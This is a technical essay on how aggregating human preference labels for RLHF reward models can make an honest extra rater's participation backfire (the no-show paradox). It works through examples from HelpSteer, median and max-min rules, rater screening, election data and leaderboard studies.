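### Keeping only the ratings that agree

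HelpSteer2 averages only some of its ratings. Three people rate each response, and two more join if the helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points. The team keeps the three ratings that agree most, and drops the prompt if those still differ by more than 2 points. This filtering and other quality checks excluded about half of all annotations from the final dataset.

If the team picks the three ratings separately for each response, an extra rater can backfire:

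| Response | Four raters | Average of the closest three | Fifth rater | New average of the closest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 2, 1 | 3.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The fifth rater prefers A, but their rating of 1 for A forms a close trio with the existing 2 and 1, which displaces both 4s. Their 0 for B is an outlier, so it has no effect. A plain average of all five ratings would have kept A ahead, 2.4 to 1.6.

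The same selection is much safer for comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the −3 to 3 scale that HelpSteer3-Preference later used. Suppose positive scores favor A, and a rater who prefers A scores a pair that already has at least three scores. If the new score is in the chosen trio and the trio spans at most 2 points, the other two scores are at least −1, so the average is at least −1/3, which rounds to zero. If the new score isn't in the trio, a fixed tie-break ensures that the same trio was chosen before. The new rater therefore can't create a label for B.

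Additional raters who favor A can make it lose its label, but only when two trios of scores tie for closest. Suppose the scores are 3, 3, 1 and −1. The three closest scores are 3, 3 and 1, so the label favors A. A new score of 1 creates another trio, 1, 1 and −1, that is just as close. If the team picks that trio, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped from reward training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, zero averages removed 22% of the samples, and wide disagreement removed another 10%.

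HelpSteer3-Preference also gives each rater a veto, because Wang and colleagues remove a pair if even one rater answers that neither response is valid. A rater who finds both responses unacceptable but A slightly less bad can therefore remove a pair in which three others preferred A. The reward model must then score the two responses from what it learned on other prompts, and it may rank B higher.

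### Median ratings

Medians limit the effect of exaggerated ratings, but they can fail participation even when everyone rates everything. Majority judgment, a voting method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed, elects the candidate with the highest median grade. Suppose two more raters join an original three:

| Raters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 original raters | Fair | Poor |
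| 1 original rater | Poor | Good |
| 2 new raters | Excellent | Good |

With the original three raters, A's median is Fair and B's is Poor, so A wins. With all five, A's median is still Fair but B's rises to Good, so the newcomers made A lose even though they graded it above B. Their "Excellent" for A counted only as a grade above Fair, while their "Good" for B raised its median two grades.

If the median of an even number of ratings is the midpoint of the middle two, adding one rater who prefers A to B can change the winner from A to B. In an example adapted from *Deepest Voting* (2021), one rater rates A at 1 and another rates it at 0.1, while both rate B at 0.5. A leads with a median of 0.55 to B's 0.5. A third rater then rates A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's median drops to 0.1, B's stays at 0.5, and B wins. A would still have led on the ordinary average, by 0.40 to 0.33.

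A compromise between the median and the average doesn't necessarily help. The median minimises the total distance to the ratings, and the average minimises the total squared distance. Minimising the sum of the distances raised to the power 1.5 gives A 0.28 and B 0.40, so A still loses.

*Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* concedes that the paradox is possible in theory but calls it impossible "as a practical matter". It also proves that majority judgment with only three grades avoids the paradox. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) accepts that result but argues that three grades aren't the best scale for democratic elections. The practical claim is hard to apply to RLHF, where only three to five people may rate a response and one of them can shift its median by a whole grade.

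None of the RLHF datasets described so far pools ratings by the median, but Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a related method for training. They fit a separate linear reward for each rater and take the median of each weight across raters, allowing cautiously for estimation error. Their guarantees against misreporting assume that the policy can adjust every feature independently.

If we ignore estimation error, that assumption also ensures that the participation criterion holds. The policy then raises a feature if its median weight is positive and lowers it if the median is negative. A new rater who wants more of the feature can't turn a positive median negative, because a new value can only move the median towards itself. If the policy must instead choose from a fixed list of responses, the criterion can fail. For example, if each response has its own feature, the median weights are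 median ratings, which have the failures described above.

### Quorums

Suppose a developer requires three labels on a pair of responses before counting them, and keeps the current model's response, A, until then. Two raters have preferred B. A third rater prefers A, but submitting that label completes the quorum, so B wins 2–1. If the third rater had stayed away, A would have remained in place. Referendums with a minimum turnout have the same flaw, since opponents who vote can make the result binding.

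Requiring a minimum number of labels *for B* avoids this. Suppose B replaces A only when at least three raters prefer B and they outnumber those who prefer A. Then a label for A can't help B meet either condition.

The closest documented case is *OpenAssistant Conversations*, whose published settings required three rankings of a set of replies. Each reply also needed three reviews, with an acceptance threshold of 0.6. These settings are data-collection targets and don't specify a response that wins by default while rankings are missing. HelpSteer2-Preference aimed for three to five raters per pair but kept some pairs with fewer than three usable answers, so three wasn't a strict quorum.

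### Screening raters

Developers often check whether a rater's answers can be trusted. One method is to drop raters who disagree with most others on a test question. Suppose eight raters split 4–4 on such a question, so the developer keeps them all. A ninth then joins, who answers "yes" to the test question and prefers A:

| | Raters who answered "yes" | Raters who answered "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
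| Eight raters | 1 for A, 3 for B | 4 for A | A wins 5–3 |
| Nine raters | 2 for A, 3 for B | 4 for A, all dropped | B wins 3–2 |

The ninth rater was honest both times. Their test answer created a majority for "yes", which removed four people who also preferred A.

Reducing the dissenters' weight instead of dropping them makes the failure less likely. If each of the four counts for half a vote, A wins 4–3. B wins only if each counts for less than a quarter of a vote.

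Screening against a fixed answer key doesn't cause this problem. Whether the developer keeps a rater depends only on that rater's own answers, so a newcomer can't get anyone else removed. The only possible change is that the newcomer's labels enter the pool if they pass. The InstructGPT team used this kind of agreement threshold. HelpSteer2's vendor, by contrast, removed annotations from people who consistently had low agreement with others, so a newcomer's answers could in principle affect whose annotations were kept. Coyne notes that Anthropic's 2022 team did not filter by agreement, though it banned a few people whose data was very poor.

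Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a suitable check when the raters extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence about facts. It is unsuitable when they represent a population's preferences or have authority, because their disagreement is then part of what the developer wants to learn.

A developer can also screen raters for self-consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in the filtering study mentioned earlier, in which the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They measured how much each rater's harm scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation across random sets of that rater's prompts. A lower ratio meant a more consistent rater. They then split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five per prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50 out of 100. Compared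 with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering out the others makes the pooled verdict stricter as well as removing random noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves the resulting reward model, and their experiment didn't test the participation criterion.

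A median cutoff can violate participation because it depends on who is in the pool. Suppose the developer keeps raters whose inconsistency is at or below the median. Of four raters, the two most consistent split 1–1, and the tie-break favors A. A fifth rater, who prefers A and is the least consistent of all, then joins. The median rises to the level of the third most consistent rater, so the developer now keeps that rater too. If that rater prefers B, B wins 2–1, and the newcomer's label doesn't count. A fixed cutoff would prevent this.

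### Giving groups equal weight

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that fitting one reward to all raters systematically disadvantages groups with minority preferences. Its evidence comes from controlled data with fixed clusters of raters rather than a production system, but this concern often motivates treating groups separately.

One option is to average within each group and then give the groups equal weight. Coyne mentions weighting by group membership as something that the evidence and authority models might recommend. Unfortunately, it can break even the Borda count, which is otherwise safe. Suppose three members of group 1 rank B, C, A and one ranks B, A, C. Group 2 has one member, who ranks A, C, B. A second person then joins group 2 with the ranking A, B, C:

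| Response | Group 1 average | Group 2 average before | Total before | Group 2 average after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The newcomer ranks A first, but adding them makes B win. Group 2's weight stayed the same when it gained a member, so the newcomer took half the influence that the first member had used to oppose B. Giving each person a fixed weight would satisfy the participation criterion again, but a group's influence would then grow with the number of its members who label.

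### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, goes further. It fits a reward for each group, then trains the policy to

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Projection Optimization* (2025) gives the objective in this form, with a different symbol for the penalty. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls the method the de facto framework for fairness between groups with diverse preferences. Rawat regards some of this work as still at the preprint stage rather than settled practice. The method is a way of training a model rather than building a dataset, and it needs data that identify each rater's group or let the developer infer it.

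Ignore the penalty, and suppose the two groups value two responses as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Group 2, one member | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| New rater in group 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Group 2, average of both | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Before the new rater joins, the worst-off group gets 0.50 from A and 0.48 from B, so the method picks A. Afterward, the worst-off group gets 0.45 from A and still 0.48 from B, so the method picks B, even though the new rater prefers A. The new rater's low values for both responses make group 2 the worse-off group under A, and the group's average still favors B because its first member strongly prefers B.

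*MPO* (2025) connects the method to maximising a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that average as low as possible. This helps explain the failure, because the newcomer shifted all the weight from group 1 to group 2 under A. With fixed weights on individuals, a new rater only adds to the total.

Maximising the value of the worst-off *individual* avoids the problem. Let m(A) and m(B) be the lowest values that any existing rater gives to A and B, and let a and b be the newcomer's values. If m(A) > m(B) and a > b, then

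min(m(A), a) > min(m(B), b)

so A still wins. In the example, treating group 1 as one person, the worst-off individual gets 0.30 from A and 0.10 from B. If A and B were tied before, they may still be tied afterwards, so the developer needs a tie-break that doesn't change when someone joins. The same proof covers whole policies. With a drift penalty, it protects the rater's value minus the penalty, so the rater can still lose some value if the policy moves closer to the reference.

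With this protection, a single rater who dislikes nearly everything can determine the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that this individual version of MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. It requires a separate reward for each person, but PRISM, for example, has only about 18 comparisons per person. *SharedRep-RLHF* questions whether even the group version stays fair when the minority is small.

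Pairwise labels also don't show who is worst off. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its Bradley–Terry fit unchanged but can change the max–min choice. If group 1's values in the example were 0.70 and 0.68 instead of 0.50 and 0.48, its members would give the same labels, but the method would pick B before the new rater arrived. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction between people without relying on the labels to settle it.

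## How often an extra rater could do harm in practice

Nobody appears to have measured how often an honest rater's labels make a reward model worse by that rater's own preferences. The nearest evidence comes from political elections, simulated elections and public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. All three differ from RLHF in ways that change the rate, sometimes by a lot.

### Instant runoff in real elections

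The best-documented no-show paradox happened in the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) analyzed the ballots in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first-place votes, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, had 58,973 and 53,810. Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

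Among Palin's voters, 34,049 ranked Begich second and Peltola last. If 6,000 of them had stayed home, Palin would have had the fewest first places, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. On these ballots, the paradox occurs only if between 5,164 and 8,407 of these voters stay home. With fewer abstentions, Palin doesn't fall behind Begich, and with more, Begich loses too many votes to beat Peltola. No single voter could have changed the result by abstaining, so the Alaska election violates the group version of participation.

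Graham-Squire and McCune call it the first documented no-show paradox in an American ranked-choice election. They attribute it to a close race in which two Republicans split the vote and one of them was unusually polarizing.

*The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) covers a wider set of 361 elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association, each reduced to its last three candidates. Only two of them (0.6%) have a documented no-show paradox. The paradox can't occur when one candidate has a majority of first-place votes. Among the 244 elections without such a candidate, the rate is 0.8%.

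In the same paper, McCune and Wilson also asked whether adding identical ballots that rank a losing candidate last could make that candidate win, which would violate negative involvement. This was possible in 12 elections, or 3.3%. The paper's much higher figure of 46% covers only the 26 elections where instant runoff and plurality chose different winners.

But nobody cast those extra ballots. In a 2023 city council race in Minneapolis, the failure would have taken at least 2,924 new voters with the same ranking, in an electorate of 7,899. A by-election on the Scottish island of Bute would have taken only 26, which is easier to imagine. The 46% is therefore the share of elections that were vulnerable. Alaska isn't among the 12, because Peltola also had the most first-place votes.

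Random models of voting give higher rates for the same failure. It is possible in 7.3% of elections if every way of dividing voters among the rankings is equally likely, and in 15.8% if each voter picks a ranking at random. These rates matter for RLHF only if a developer uses instant runoff on whole rankings.

### Condorcet-consistent rules in simulations

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, studied six Condorcet-consistent rules and asked how often a single voter would do better by staying home. They counted cases exactly where they could, and elsewhere simulated a million elections for each combination of voters and alternatives. The table shows the highest rate they found for three of the rules at any number of voters:

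| Rule | Alternatives | Random rankings | Spatial model | Mallows model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 4 | 7.0% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Copeland | 30 | 31.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Maximin | 4 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximin | 30 | 28.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Black | 4 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Black | 30 | 5.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In the spatial model, voters and alternatives are random points in a square, and voters prefer nearer alternatives. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings are random variations on one shared ranking. Raters who judge answers to the same question probably agree more than random rankings do, so the last two columns are likely closer to what happens in practice.

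These percentages are the share of elections in which at least one voter would gain by abstaining. The chance that a particular voter would gain is lower.

Small panels are safer still, at least with three alternatives. The exact formula for Copeland gives no failures with up to four voters. Five voters can divide among the six possible rankings in 252 ways, and two of these (0.8%) fail. In one of them, two voters rank B, A, C, one ranks A, C, B, and two rank C, B, A. The majorities form a cycle, and a fixed tie-break picks A. If one of the C, B, A voters had not voted, B would have won, an outcome that voter prefers to A winning. The failure rate peaks at 1.6% with 13 voters.

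As the electorate grows, the single-voter rate falls towards zero, because one ballot seldom decides the result. The failure can still affect groups in a large electorate, since it can also occur when every voter is replaced with a thousand identical ones.

Brandt and colleagues also checked 315 sets of complete rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Four contained a failure under at least one of the six rules. Copeland failed in one and maximin in none. The sets aren't a random sample, and even if they were, maximin's zero failures in 315 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. The study doesn't cover the ranked pairs rule or voters who abstain as a group.

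### Raters, responses and cycles

Failures of this kind are unlikely in most preference datasets. A Condorcet-consistent rule can hurt an honest rater only if there are at least three responses, several raters label the same pairs, and the majorities are close. Most pairs seem to get only one rater, and the projects described earlier that collect three to five labels per pair mostly compare two responses.

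These failures can't happen if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without the rater, so it matters how often majorities form cycles. If five raters rank responses at random, there is no Condorcet winner in 6.9% of cases with three responses and 13.9% with four. Real groups seem to agree much more than random rankings would suggest. McCune and Wilson note that essentially all actual three-candidate elections have a Condorcet winner.

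Longer lists look worse. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A short calculation for three raters with random rankings shows why. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we split n responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so

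P(no cycle) ≤ (17/18)^(n/3)

when n is a multiple of three. With 30 responses, the chance of a cycle is therefore at least 44%, and with 300 it is at least 99.7%.

The theorem assumes at least three raters, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of every response. The draws may be uniform or follow the Luce model, in which raters fill each place in the ranking by choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so no response can become arbitrarily worse than the others as the list grows. Without these limits, a list with a few good answers and many bad ones might have cycles only among the bad ones.

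A cycle also doesn't always lead to a no-show paradox. It can sit far down the ranking, and even when it involves the top responses, an extra rater may do no harm. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero, but far more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. No published dataset comes close to having several people rank hundreds of answers to one prompt.

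When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to uneven labels, how often an extra rater does harm depends on how far one label can move a score. Counting cycles is not enough, because the earlier example with five responses had a Condorcet winner throughout and the extra rater's favorite still lost. Suppose nobody has compared A with B, and each response has its own free score. One more label for B over C raises B's score by 0.18 if the tally between them is 5–5, but by only 0.002 if it is 500–500. If A's lead over B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the extra label puts B ahead of A 18% of the time in the first case and 0.2% in the second. This harms the extra rater if they prefer A to B.

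These numbers are invented, and a real reward model would spread the label's effect over shared parameters. Still, judging from them, this kind of harm seems most likely where labels are sparse, as they normally are in RLHF data.

### Leaderboards that turn on a few votes

On public leaderboards, a few votes can change a Bradley–Terry ranking even when the data are plentiful. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed those votes and refitted the scores exactly. Every change they report is therefore real, but the approximation might have missed a smaller set.

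| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 above another. MT-bench's rankings were much harder to change by removing votes. Huang and colleagues suggest this is likely because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators.

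These are worst cases, because the researchers were looking for the two votes, out of 57,477, whose removal would do the most damage. There are about 1.65 billion possible pairs, and removing one chosen at random would almost certainly not have changed the result.

Besides sensitivity, a no-show paradox requires that the people whose votes we remove prefer the model that gains from the removal to the one it replaces. In the basketball data, a few games can decide which team comes first, but this isn't a no-show paradox because games have no preferences about the ranking.

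On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses for the version of GPT-4 that gained when they were removed. It had lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, which ranked 43rd and 45th, and the votes lowered its score, as one would expect. There could still be a strict failure if one of the voters liked Vicuna best but preferred the demoted GPT-4 to the one that came first, because an honest vote would then have worked against that second preference. The data don't record how either voter compared the two GPT-4 versions, so nobody can tell whether this happened.

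Research on "stable" leaderboards addresses a different problem. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues call a top-k list locally stable if there is no model outside it that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on it. In one of their examples, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top, although 40% of users prefer f to all three. In experiments with data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), they found that the usual ranking can violate local stability.

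Local stability concerns whom a list represents for a fixed set of users, so it doesn't settle what happens when someone joins. Haghtalab and colleagues give a second population with exactly the same pairwise tallies, in which every user's favorite is among the top three. Anyone studying participation therefore can't tell from tallies alone who gains or loses from a ranking, and needs to know which labels came from the same person.

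### A leave-one-rater-out test

The Llama experiment and the filtering study described earlier didn't test participation, but anyone with a dataset that identifies its raters could do so:

1. Fit the reward to everyone's labels.
2. Remove all of one rater's labels and fit it again, with the same prompts, responses and training settings.
3. Look for pairs where the response that rater prefers scores higher without their labels and lower with them. Check the top response to each prompt in the same way.
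4. Put the labels back and repeat for every other rater.

The test should also count the pairs that move in the rater's favor, because otherwise ordinary training noise could be mistaken for a paradox. Suppose that retraining a network on identical data with a new random seed reverses 2% of pairs. About half of these reversals would go against any given rater, so a 1% rate of apparent harm would not by itself be evidence of a paradox.

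Using the same seeds for both fits and giving the removed labels zero weight can reduce the noise, because the remaining labels then arrive in the same order. A simpler starting point would be a linear reward on fixed features with a small penalty on the weights. That fit has a single optimum, so the seed doesn't matter, and refitting it a thousand times takes little compute. For a full language model, a researcher could follow Huang and colleagues and use an approximation to find the raters most likely to have hurt themselves by taking part, then retrain only for those raters.

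Three public datasets suit different parts of the question:

| Dataset | What raters did | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Groups of five ranked four statements, in 2,710 elections | Copeland and other voting rules, and shared parameters |
| Community Alignment | Picked the best of four responses, with ten or more raters on some prompts | Whether shared parameters hurt a rater's favorite |
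| PRISM | Compared responses, with one rater per prompt | Effects on a rater's other prompts |

The Habermas Machine data, which Nasipuri and colleagues used to compare linear rewards, are the best place to start. Each rater ranked all four statements, so their preference on every pair is known, and a voting rule can be applied without training. But removing one of five raters leaves four, so many pairs will tie 2–2. The researcher would have to choose a tie-break in advance and report how much the results depend on it. If Copeland showed no failures in the 2,710 elections, the true rate for elections like these would probably be below about 0.1%.

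The test misses some of the harm when rankings are incomplete. Community Alignment's raters picked only a favorite, so the test can't detect a switch from their second choice to their last. In PRISM, removing a rater also removes every label on that rater's prompts, so comparing the fits with and without the rater on those same labels mostly shows whether training worked. A better design would keep some of each person's labels out of both fits and use them only to judge the result.

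Inconsistent raters are harder to deal with. Someone who prefers A today and B tomorrow will sometimes appear to have hurt themselves by taking part when their answer was nearly random. Asking people to label some pairs twice would give an estimate of how often this happens. The researcher should also remove whole groups of like-minded raters at once, since several thousand voters together could have changed the result of the Alaska election, though no single voter could.
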